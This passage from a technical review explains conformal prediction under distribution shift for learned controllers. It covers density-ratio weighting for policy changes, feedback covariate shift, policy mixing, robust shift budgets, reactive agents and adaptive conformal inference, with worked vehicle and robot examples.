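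Without a density ratio, the engineer can still limit the possible loss of coverage if the score changes gradually with the state and action and the new inputs lie close to the old ones. Mittal and Gupta derive such a bound from the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the vehicle's states at k = 0.3, the bound allows coverage to fall by about 30 percentage points, while the actual loss is 2. This distance also doesn't determine the weights. In their counterexample, a density alternates between slightly high and slightly low on stripes. As the stripes get thinner, the probability has less distance to move, but the density ratio stays just as far from 1.

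### A fixed world model on a robot arm

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* contains the most direct test of policy weights on a learned model. In the robot-arm experiment where a tilt towards large movements cut coverage to 55%, Mittal and Gupta also reweighted the calibration scores, once with the exact ratio and once with a ratio that a classifier learned. Each of the 50 repetitions used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws.

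| Total variation distance between calibration and test inputs | No weights | Exact ratio | Learned ratio | Learned ratio, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Weighting restored the target coverage even at the strongest tilt, and the average radius grew by only 8% between the first row and the last. The cap raised the effective sample size at the strongest tilt from 73 to 125, but it also moved the weighted distribution 18.7% away from the real target in total variation, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

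That distance limits how much coverage wrong weights can cost. For the uncapped learned ratio it was under 1%, which guaranteed about 89% coverage. Because the distance depends on the unknown true ratio, Mittal and Gupta also bound it by the classifier's performance. Let Δ be the classifier's excess log loss, the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier. If its probabilities stay between f and 1 − f and it sees equal numbers of calibration and target inputs, then

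coverage ≥ 1 − α − √(2Δ) / f.

In the experiment, f was 0.05 and Δ was below 0.0001. Even at this high accuracy, the bound guaranteed only 66.5% coverage at the strongest tilt, because dividing by f amounts to assuming that every input has the most extreme weight.

The conditions were close to ideal. The tilt depended on a single number, and logistic regression had the right form to learn it. Calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 transitions, with replacement, so without a tilt, a test transition had about a 93% chance of being in the calibration set. The experiment is good evidence that the weights achieve the theorem's guarantee on a real network's errors. But it does not test the hard part of a policy change, which is estimating how the arm's states would shift under a controller that nobody has run.

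### Predicting the return of a whole run

Before deploying a policy, an operator may want to know how well a complete run will go. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) constructs intervals for the total reward of a target policy over a fixed number of steps. Each run counts as one data point, with the starting state as input and the total reward as outcome. The paper assumes the logged runs are independent, so correlation within a run is not a problem.

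The whole-run ratio is hard to avoid here because the outcome depends on every action. Foffano and colleagues reduce its variance by averaging. They weight each pair of starting state and total reward by the product of action ratios, averaged over all logged runs with that start and total. The usual coverage guarantees for exact and estimated weights still hold.

The method was tested on an inventory problem in which a store holds at most 10 items and decides each day how many to order. The logging policy ordered a random amount 40% of the time and otherwise followed an optimal rule. The target policies ordered a random amount between 15% and 65% of the time. At either 15% or 65%, each step multiplies the second moment of the product of likelihood ratios by about 1.22, so it reaches about 56 after 20 steps and 3,200 after 40.

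With 20 steps, their intervals reached roughly the target coverage of 90% across the whole range of target policies. A standard importance-sampling method with no coverage guarantee lost coverage as the policies became more different, and with 40 steps the loss was very rapid. The choice of score also mattered, because a conventional score centres the interval on the old policy's reward, so the interval has to become very wide to include the new policy's reward. Calibrating the upper and lower ends separately lets the interval shift towards the new reward instead.

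The weights came from counting runs, which is possible only when starting states and total rewards take few values. Foffano and colleagues also describe training a neural network to predict the weights, but found this hard when the policies differed greatly. Over a long horizon, the product is near zero for most runs and very large for a few, so a network tends to learn to output zero. A robot with continuous states would face this difficulty from the start. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) extends the one-step method to runs with several agents, where changing one agent's policy may also affect the others' behavior.

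### When the calibration data choose the policy

Everything so far assumes the engineer fixed the target policy without looking at the calibration data. Suppose instead the engineer estimates the miss rates of 20 candidate policies from the same calibration set and deploys the one with the lowest estimate. If all 20 are equally good and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the winner's estimate will be about 5.6 points too low on average. Correct weights for each candidate do not remove this bias, because it comes from choosing the lowest estimate.

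The proof of weighted coverage uses the probability that each listed point is the test point. If point 7 had been the test point, the actual test point would have taken its place in the calibration set, and the engineer might have designed a different policy as a result. The weight of point 7 has to be calculated with that other policy. A shift that depends on earlier data in this way is called feedback covariate shift, and it can build up over many rounds of choosing inputs and learning from the outcomes.

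In their 2024 paper, Prinster and colleagues derive the correct weights from their formula for any joint density. Given the list of points, the chance that zᵢ is the test point is

(sum of the joint density over all orderings that end in zᵢ) / (sum over all orderings).

The sums run over (n + 1)! orderings, but under feedback covariate shift the unknown distribution of outcomes given inputs contributes the same factor to every ordering and cancels. The weights then depend only on the rule that chose the inputs, which is known when the agent is software. The first n points are independent draws, so their order does not matter. After t further steps, the exact weights take about (n+1)(n+2)⋯(n+t) evaluations, which is still about 10²⁰ for 100 initial points and 10 steps.

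Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few steps. Going back two steps takes about 12,000 evaluations in this example, and going back three takes 1.3 million. In simulated protein design with a neural network, going back three or four steps kept coverage at the target over 10 rounds, while standard conformal prediction and a correction for a single round of feedback both fell below it. The intervals were sometimes infinite, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the design policy was too aggressive. The three-step version also maintained coverage over 70 rounds of active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks the data point it is most uncertain about, but adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the prediction sets after each hit or miss, did not.

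The truncated weights no longer have an exact guarantee. If the policy is designed only once, the simpler remedy is to reserve calibration data that weren't used to design it, so that the shift doesn't depend on those data. This stops working when a planner uses the prediction sets to choose actions, because the calibration data then affect where the system goes.

### Limiting how far the new policy can move

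Infinite intervals suggest controlling the policy rather than the sets. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, such as 1 for a broken constraint and 0 otherwise. They mix the two policies by capping the probability of each action at c times its probability under the safe policy and then rescaling:

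mixed policy ∝ min( optimised policy, c · safe policy ).

Suppose the safe policy picks three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the optimised policy picks them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Capping each optimised probability at c = 2 times the safe one gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The third action, which the optimised policy favours, becomes less likely, but the agent can still explore it. A very small c gives back the safe policy, and a very large c gives the optimised policy. At run time, the agent can draw an action from the optimised policy and reject it with the right probability, so it doesn't have to compute the scaling factor.

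The calibration data determine c. Starting from a small value, the method reweights the losses recorded under the safe policy, adds a worst-case loss for the test point, and raises c as long as the total stays at or below α. It stops at the first failure, even if some larger value would pass again. The deployed policy's expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in c when one data point is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and a typical change of 5%, the bound is 14.5%. Replacing one point out of thousands should change c very little, but with a small log this term could use up much of the safety margin.

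The experiments support the method without quite testing the theorem. Exact weights were too expensive, so Prinster and colleagues treated all past policies as one mixture and estimated the worst-case weight from samples. In active learning on three data sets, including one of robot arm movements, the mixed policy kept constraint violations at the chosen 20% while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the constraint. A harder test used a small language model to propose sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Control lowered this share, and limits above 60% also led to slightly better final designs, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts. A laboratory can live with 60% failures, but a vehicle cannot. (A further experiment, on medical question answering,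 tested a related method that sets a filter on the answers and leaves the policy alone.)

The largest gap for control is that the theorem assumes the situations in which the agent acts come from a distribution that doesn't depend on its policy. That is reasonable for patients' questions, but a controller's actions determine its next state. Capping the action ratio at each step doesn't cap the occupancy ratio, because small differences in steering can add up to a large difference in position. One could treat a complete run as a single action, but the cap would then apply to the product of the action ratios, which can have high variance. The safe policy also has to be random enough to give some probability to every action the optimised policy might take.

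### Policy shift and correlated data together

A typical log is one long run under the old policy, so the engineer has to deal with both correlation and policy shift. The mixing bounds account only for the correlation, and weighted conformal prediction only for the shift.

The 2024 theorem of Prinster and colleagues formally covers both, since it allows any joint density, but it isn't useful for consecutive transitions. Each transition starts where the previous one ended, so the order can be recovered from the unordered list, and the last transition is certain to be the test point. That point receives all the weight, and the prediction set contains every possible outcome. Leaving out some transitions hides the order, but computing the weights then requires the probability of moving from one kept state to the next, which requires knowing the dynamics.

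In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) address both problems for the discounted reward of an endless run. They draw a random subset of the logged transitions, which makes the chosen points less correlated, and use estimated density ratios to decide which points to favour. Working with single steps avoids the product of action ratios. But their coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data and depends on the quality of the estimated ratios. It also depends on a learned distribution of rewards, because no finite log contains the reward of an endless run.

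For one-step prediction sets, the blocking argument combines with the weighted theorem in a few lines. Keep m transitions from the settled logging run, spaced K steps apart. Treating them as independent changes the probability of coverage by at most mβ(K). For a test transition from the target policy that is independent of the run,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − mβ(K) − ½ · E| ŵ(X) − w(X) |,

where ŵ is the estimated ratio, scaled as before and fitted on separate data. For the vehicle, 99 transitions spaced 20 steps apart make the mixing term about 0.0001. With the exact state ratio for k = 0.3, a log of 1,980 transitions therefore guarantees at least 89.99% coverage.

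The last term dominates in practice. Correlation reduces the effective amount of data, and a longer log makes up for that. But a longer log from a deterministic controller contains no more of the target policy's actions than a short one.

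## Shifts that no known density ratio describes

Reweighting old inputs cannot correct for a change in the system itself, such as the worn steering motor. Wet roads and pedestrians who react to the way a car drives have a similar effect. An engineer who cannot describe such a change exactly can still rely mainly on recent data, or make the prediction sets large enough for any change up to a stated size. Both approaches have proven guarantees, but these depend on the size of the shift, which the engineer cannot determine from the old calibration data.

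### Weights that favour recent data

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each calibration score a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, which the engineer fixes before seeing the data. A natural choice is ρ^j for a score j steps old, with ρ slightly below 1. The test point has weight 1, and the threshold is again a weighted quantile with an added infinite score. Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, which remove the effect of a known shift, fixed weights only limit the effect of an unknown one, but they keep the full coverage guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

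Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the test score last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after score i and the test score have traded places. Write ṽᵢ for vᵢ divided by the total weight, and TV for total variation distance. Then, for data with any joint distribution,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ ṽᵢ · TV(S, Sⁱ).

The proof follows a miss through a swap.

1. Suppose the set misses, so the test score is above the weighted quantile of the whole list. Swap it with score i. The high score now carries weight vᵢ, which is no more than the 1 it had before, so the quantile cannot rise and the high score is still above it.
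2. A miss therefore implies that position i of the swapped list holds a score above the quantile. In the original list, the probability of this event differs by at most TV(S, Sⁱ).
3. Average over all positions, using the weights ṽᵢ. In any list, the positions above the weighted (1 − α)-quantile hold at most a fraction α of the weight. The probability of a miss is therefore at most α plus the weighted sum of distances.

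The bound involves only the scores. As Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their proof, scores are functions of the data, so a swap cannot change the distribution of the scores more than it changes the distribution of the data. The change in the scores may be much smaller. With a correct model of the vehicle, for example, every swap distance would be zero even in a strongly correlated run.

If the points are independent, TV(S, Sⁱ) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of score i and the test score. The bound is then small if old points whose distribution differs much from the present one have small weights.

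### A motor that wears out slowly

Suppose the motor's output falls steadily over 1,000 days, from 100% to 50% of each command. The engineer records one transition each day, after the vehicle has settled, so the scores are nearly independent. The standard deviation of the error rises from 1.155 to 1.51. The table shows how different weights perform for a 90% prediction on the following day.

| Weights | Bound on the coverage gap | Approximate coverage | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets |
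|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15 points | 84% | 1,000 | 1 point |
| ρ = 0.99 | 4 points | 89% | 199 | 2 points |
| ρ = 0.95 | 0.8 points | 93% | 39 | 4 points |

Faster forgetting reduces the bias from old data but makes the threshold vary more from sample to sample. With ρ = 0.95, the infinite score has 5% of the weight, which widens the intervals and raises coverage above the target. With ρ = 0.9, it has at least 10%, so every 90% set is infinite. In general, the sets can be finite only if ρ > 1 − α.

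This requirement limits how strict a coverage target can be under drift. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation per step, Barber and colleagues' bound on the coverage gap is 2ε/(1 − ρ). Because 1 − ρ must be below α, the bound is larger than 2ε/α. The worn motor has ε ≈ 0.0002, so at a 99% target the bound is at least 4 percentage points, four times the permitted miss rate of 1%.

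For a sudden change k steps ago, the bound is ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, it is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. The weights provide little protection until the bound shrinks.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights using linear regression, with ρ = 0.99 and a target coverage of 90%. They also fitted the regression itself with weights that favour recent data.

| Data | No weights | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and weighted fit |
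|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no shift | 90.0% (width 3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulation, steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity transfers between two Australian states | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Weighting the scores recovered most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Refitting the model as well brought coverage slightly closer to the target and made the intervals narrower than the unweighted ones. An engineer who can retrain a dynamics model on recent data should probably do that before adjusting its prediction sets.

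### Why correlated data make the bound loose

The swap bound holds under any kind of dependence, but it can be much too loose for a single long run. Suppose the gentler policy, k = 0.1, produces both the calibration run and the test point, so there is no shift. Successive errors have a correlation of about 0.73, and neighbouring scores differ by less than 0.8 standard deviations of the error 81% of the time, compared with 67% for unrelated scores.

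Swapping the test score with one from the middle of the run puts it next to scores that are almost unrelated to it. The probability that neighbouring scores are close therefore changes by 14 percentage points, so TV(S, Sⁱ) is at least 0.14 for almost every i. With equal weights, the bound on the coverage gap stays at about 14 points or more, however long the run is.

Barber and Pananjady raise this objection to the swap distance. Their bound, based on the switch coefficient, is about 6 points for this policy with 1,000 transitions. But it is most useful for stationary processes, and a wearing motor is not stationary. An engineer who faces both dependence and drift can thin the run until the remaining scores are nearly independent, then weight them by age. Keeping every 50th score makes the drift between consecutive scores 50 times as large, so this works only if the system changes much more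 slowly than its dependence on past states fades.

### Enlarging the sets for the worst case

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the distribution of the test scores lies within a set distance of the distribution of the calibration scores. The engineer chooses this distance, called the shift budget, and then sets a threshold that reaches the target coverage for every distribution within the budget.

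The correction is simplest for total variation distance. Suppose a threshold covers a fraction p of the calibration distribution. If the test distribution is within distance r, the threshold covers at least p − r of it, because r limits the change in the probability of any event. In the worst case, a fraction r of the scores moves from below the threshold to above it. The engineer therefore needs p = 1 − α + r, and takes the

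⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + r)⌉-th smallest

calibration score as the threshold. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), which predicts whether a running system will meet a formal specification, gives the same total variation correction.

With a 90% target, a budget of 0.05 raises the vehicle's radius from 1.90 to 2.26, and a budget of 0.09 raises it to 2.97. At a budget of 0.1 the radius becomes infinite. The fully worn motor moves the error distribution by 0.13 in total variation distance, so no finite radius is safe for every shift of that size, although a radius of 2.49 would be enough for this one. Total variation distance doesn't measure how far scores move, so the method has to allow for 13% of them becoming arbitrarily large.

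### Other ways to measure a shift

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure the shift by an f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average, over the calibration distribution, of a convex function f of the density ratio between test and calibration scores, with f(1) = 0. Examples are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with f(t) = t log t, and χ², which is the variance of the density ratio. The engineer needs an upper bound on the divergence but does not need to know the ratio.

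They show that the worst case depends only on how much probability lies below the threshold. If the calibration distribution puts p there, the least that a test distribution within the budget can put there is the smallest z with

p · f(z/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − z)/(1 − p)) ≤ budget.

The engineer raises p until z reaches 1 − α, using a short numerical search. For χ², z has the closed form z = p − √(χ² · p(1 − p)). Cauchois and colleagues require f to grow faster than linearly, which heavily penalizes moving probability to places where the calibration distribution has almost none. Total variation does not meet this condition, but the direct argument above covers it.

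Wasserstein distances measure how far scores move. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest displacement needed to turn one distribution into the other, so the correction adds the assumed bound on this distance to the threshold. The Lévy–Prokhorov version uses two bounds, one on how far most scores move and one on the fraction that may move any distance. Its correction raises the quantile level by that fraction and then adds the displacement bound to the resulting threshold. The appendix to *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives this correction, which it takes from Aolaritei and colleagues.

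For the worn motor and a large calibration set, the methods give the following 90% radii if the engineer somehow knows the exact size of the shift:

| Measure | Size of the shift | Radius | Coverage with the worn motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.13 | infinite | 100% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.088 | 2.70 | 93% |
| χ² | 0.43 | 2.77 | 93% |
| ∞-Wasserstein | infinite | infinite | 100% |
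| Lévy–Prokhorov | all but 3% of scores move by at most 0.4 | 2.49 | 90% |

The ∞-Wasserstein distance is infinite because the wear multiplies every error by about 1.3, and normally distributed errors have no upper limit. The Lévy–Prokhorov version sets aside the few largest errors and gives a radius very close to the ideal one. But its advantage here comes from choosing a good pair of budgets with full knowledge of both distributions.

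All of these budgets treat changes in the inputs and changes in the dynamics alike. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects to this and develops a finer-grained method. If an engineer can correct for a new policy with density ratios, it makes sense to reserve the budget for the change in the motor.

The budget can apply to scores or to whole trajectories. The 2023 verification paper and a follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), assume a limit on the shift between trajectories. This limit also holds for the scores, but it may be far larger than they require. For the worn motor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between trajectories grows by about 0.07 per step and reaches 0.80 after ten steps. A budget of 0.80 would require calibrating a 90% set at the 99.999% level, which takes about 77,000 independent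 runs.

### When people react to the controller

A car that changes its driving can change how pedestrians walk. Suppose the car plans to stay clear of a circle of radius R metres around each pedestrian's predicted position, and that 90% of pedestrians stay within 3 − R/2 metres of the prediction. With R = 4, 90% of pedestrians stay within 1 metre, so an engineer who recalibrates on these data would set R = 1. The car would then pass closer, pedestrians would swerve more, and 90% coverage would require a radius of 2.5 metres. Only R = 2 would remain unchanged after recalibration, because 90% of pedestrians then stay within 2 metres.

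Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin before each change of policy. In every episode they run the current policy many times and compute the radius q that those runs require. The next radius then has to satisfy

next radius ≥ q + κ · |next radius − current radius|.

The constant κ limits how much the required radius can change per metre of change in the planned radius. It is the sensitivity of the car's controls to the radius multiplied by the sensitivity of the pedestrian's path to the controls. In the example, κ = 1/2, q = 1 and the current radius is 4, so the smallest solution is 2 and the first update is already safe. The correction has the ∞-Wasserstein form because it assumes that no pedestrian's path shifts by more than a known distance.

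If κ is less than 1 and the first radius is safe, each new policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. The experiments used α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A failure probability of 5% per episode sums to 100% over 20 episodes, so the theorem does not rule out that at least one of those policies falls short of 90% safety.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per episode, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78. The method maintained the target coverage for both the pedestrian's path and the safety constraint. Recalibrating without the margin covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early episodes, but coverage recovered as the radius settled. Two methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage of the pedestrian's path also fell to near zero.

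A second simulation put one controlled quadcopter among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to 3.8 metres after one episode and to about 1 metre after five, and coverage stayed above 90%. Every method avoided all collisions, with or without the margin. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to the change of policy, so this experiment hardly tests the correction. It also used κ = 0.6, while the proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3.

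### Recalibrating until nothing changes

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) deploy a controller, collect new trajectories, recalibrate and repeat, without using a budget. Each round moves the threshold only 80–90% of the way to its new value. The process converges if the threshold and the agents' behaviour respond weakly enough to each other, because each round then shrinks the remaining change. The coverage guarantee applies only to the controller the process converges to, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

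They compared their method with a single calibration on the same total number of trajectories. In the two-agent simulations, only one agent adjusted its plans for uncertainty, and the permitted miss rate was 15%. In the three-agent simulations, all three did, and the permitted miss rate was 10%.

| Agents | Method | Prediction misses | Collisions | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
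| 2 | No prediction sets | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | One calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No prediction sets | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

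Because the other agents reacted, a single calibration was far too cautious with two agents, where the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer therefore cannot assume that more cautious driving will make other people easier to predict. Convergence was also unreliable with three agents. Repeated calibration without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the sets started changing again when Binny and Dixit continued. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable.

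### Generating data for new conditions

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the budget small by first predicting the shift. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, determines how the environment behaves. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, generates calibration scores for the observed value of that quantity. Robust conformal prediction then only has to account for the difference between the generated scores and the real ones.

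The experiments used a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. Ten test environments shifted the obstacles' goals by increasing amounts. Five supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were new to it. The experiments measured the obstacles' average sideways speed. With a 90% coverage target, calibration data from a single environment led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. Generated scores without a robust margin also led to some violations. Both versions with a margin reached the target coverage in all ten environments and avoided nearly all collisions.

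Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even when coverage was poor, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the prediction sets were valid. The method may also be too slow, since generating 500 to 1,000 scores and planning took up to about half a second, while the simulated vehicle acted every eighth of a second. It does not handle obstacles that react to the vehicle's plans, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

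### Where the shift budget comes from

Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible amounts of future shift, which they call well motivated but "still heuristic". Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know the budget without prior knowledge. The planning studies obtain their budgets from physical assumptions, from test data or from similar conditions.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the pedestrian's sensitivity from physical limits on how strongly each step depends on the one before. The resulting constant can justify a proof, but it grows exponentially with the horizon and may be too loose to use. For their own simulated pedestrian, the formula gives about 190 over 50 steps, even if the car never comes closer than 0.8 units. A change of 0.01 in the car's velocity command would then add 1.9 to the radius, more than twice the final radius of 0.78. They suggest estimating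 the sensitivities from simulated policies instead, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the estimates. The method also needs a starting radius known to be safe. They recommend a large one, but that may leave a car in a narrow street with no feasible plan.

One of Rahaman and colleagues' methods estimates the budget from a few trajectories recorded in the test environment. But if these trajectories are independent of each other and of the test run, nine of them are enough to calibrate a finite 90% set directly, without a budget. Estimating a distance between two distributions usually takes more data than that. A measured budget is most useful when it carries over to conditions with no data. For such conditions, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar known conditions. This works only if behaviour changes smoothly between conditions, but a crowd that walks calmly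 at two traffic densities might panic at a third.

Their other method uses the diffusion model's training error to bound the 2-Wasserstein distance, a kind of average displacement, and then applies the correction for the largest displacement. The average displacement can be small even when the largest is not, so this step needs further assumptions about the scores.

If the budget is smaller than the true shift, a weaker guarantee may still hold. With total variation, coverage is at least 1 − α plus the budget minus the true shift. If an engineer allows for a shift of 0.05 and the worn motor causes one of 0.13, the guaranteed coverage is 82% and the actual coverage is about 87%. Cauchois and colleagues give a similar formula for f-divergences. With a χ² budget of 0.1, less than a quarter of the true shift, the guaranteed coverage is about 83% and the actual coverage is about 89%. With a displacement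 budget, the loss of coverage depends on how many scores lie just below the threshold. If most of them do, a displacement slightly larger than the budget can remove nearly all coverage.

Testing can reveal a budget that is much too small, but only at moderate coverage targets. An engineer needs about 150 independent test runs to detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 82% with 90% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At a 99.9% target, detecting even a doubled miss rate takes about 12,000 runs, and the motor may wear further before the engineer has collected them.

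## Adjusting the sets online: adaptive conformal inference

An operator who sees each outcome soon after predicting it can enlarge the sets when they miss too often, without having to guess the size of a shift in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a one-line rule called adaptive conformal inference (ACI). The rule brings the long-run fraction of covered steps to its target on every data sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, but it does not control which steps the sets miss.

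### The update

ACI makes the miscoverage level adjustable. At step t it forms the usual prediction set, but at level α_t instead of α. Once the outcome is known, err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005. With α = 0.1, each hit raises the level by 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller. Each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so one miss cancels nine hits.

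Suppose the vehicle runs under the logging policy with a large calibration set:

| Step | Level α_t | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1.90 | hit |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 1.90 | hit |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 1.89 | miss |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 1.92 | miss |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 1.95 | hit |
| 6 | 0.0925 | 1.94 | |

The level can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the set contains every outcome, and above 1 it is empty.

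### Why the long-run guarantee holds

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. A single update changes it by less than γ. Once it is below 0, the set contains everything, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. Once it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next result is a miss and the level falls.
2. Add up the updates from step 1 to step T. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
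3. Rearranging gives: number of misses − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ. Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

| fraction of misses − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.009 after 20,000.

Most of this allowance is for too few misses. For too many, the relevant difference, α₁ − α_{T+1}, is at most α₁ + γ, so the number of misses never exceeds its target by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the run. This raises the miss rate by at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.1 points after 20,000. The guarantee against undercoverage is therefore much tighter than the two-sided bound.

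The proof assumes nothing about the data or the model, but it requires that the sets can become infinite. Suppose an adversary places the outcome outside the predicted set whenever that set is finite. If the level starts at 0.1, 23 misses in a row push it below 0. ACI then repeats a cycle of nine infinite sets and one miss, which is how the everything-or-nothing predictor behaves.

A planner cannot use an infinite set, so an engineer may want to keep the level within fixed limits. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, had claimed a long-run guarantee for this version, but they now report that their theorem was false. The two-sided bound fails even on a constant data stream. If every forecast is exactly right and an upper limit on the level prevents empty sets, the method never misses, and coverage stays 10 points above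 target. This does not harm safety, but a lower limit above 0 is more dangerous because it rules out the infinite sets that cap extra misses at 21.

### Choosing the step size

Suppose the steering motor suddenly wears out and the calibration scores still come from the healthy motor. The radius has to rise from 1.90 to 2.49, so the level must fall from 0.1 to about 0.031. This takes 0.069/γ extra misses, by the identity in step 3. The table ignores random fluctuations during the recovery, and its last column assumes independent errors and no shift.

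| Step size γ | Most extra misses on any data | Extra misses after the motor wears out | Steps until coverage is back to 88% | Standard deviation of coverage without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 201 | 137 | 2,200 | 0.5 points |
| 0.005 | 21 | 14 | 220 | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 22 | 4.7 points |

With a large step size γ, the sets adapt quickly but become erratic. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row, starting from a level of 0.1, produce an infinite set.

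Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off in a hidden Markov model, where an unobserved state of the environment changes randomly and determines the distribution of the data. They assume a fixed score and calibration set, and a process that has settled. Call the level that would give exact coverage in the current state the ideal level. The mean squared difference between coverage at a single step and its target is then at most

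L(1 + γ)/γ · (average change in the ideal level per step) + Lγ/2,

where L measures how steeply coverage depends on the level and equals 1 in the best case. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly and the second is the cost of noise. The best step size is √(2 × average change).

When the motor wears out over 1,000 days, the ideal level moves by about 0.00007 per day. In an environment that kept shifting at that speed, the best step size would be about 0.012. Even with L = 1, the bound would allow a typical coverage error of 11 percentage points at a single step. The theorem is a useful guide to step size, but it is too weak to certify a particular prediction.

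### Coverage on real sequences

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard financial model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. They measured local coverage over windows of 500 days. On the four stocks they show, a fixed level of 0.1 clearly failed in some periods, including the 2008 crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. ACI's local coverage varied no more than it would if each day's set had an independent 10% chance of missing, and ACI performed well on all 12 stocks.

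They also replicated the core of a *Washington Post* method for predicting county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election. The counties reported from east to west, so the data shifted at each time zone. Coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped at these shifts with the fixed level but stayed near 90% with ACI.

The choice of score had a large effect. In the stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without that division, ACI's local coverage varied much more because the typical size of the scores kept changing. ACI works best when the score already removes most of the predictable variation, so a dynamics model would also benefit from dividing each error by its predicted scale.

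Average coverage over a long window can also hide regular variation within it. Opoku and Banahene measured how far coverage in each hour of the day was from 90%. With ACI and a ridge regression forecaster, the average difference was 5.3 percentage points on electricity data and 6.9 on weather data, compared with about 1 point expected from chance alone. Giving more weight to calibration scores from similar hours reduced the differences to 1.7 and 1.2 points.

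Their study also shows that comparisons of set size can mislead when the methods use different point forecasts. An earlier version reported that a new method's sets were 28% and 42% narrower than ACI's, but the new method had used a better forecast. When both methods used the same forecast, the advantage fell to 0% and 0.9%.

### What a correct average can hide

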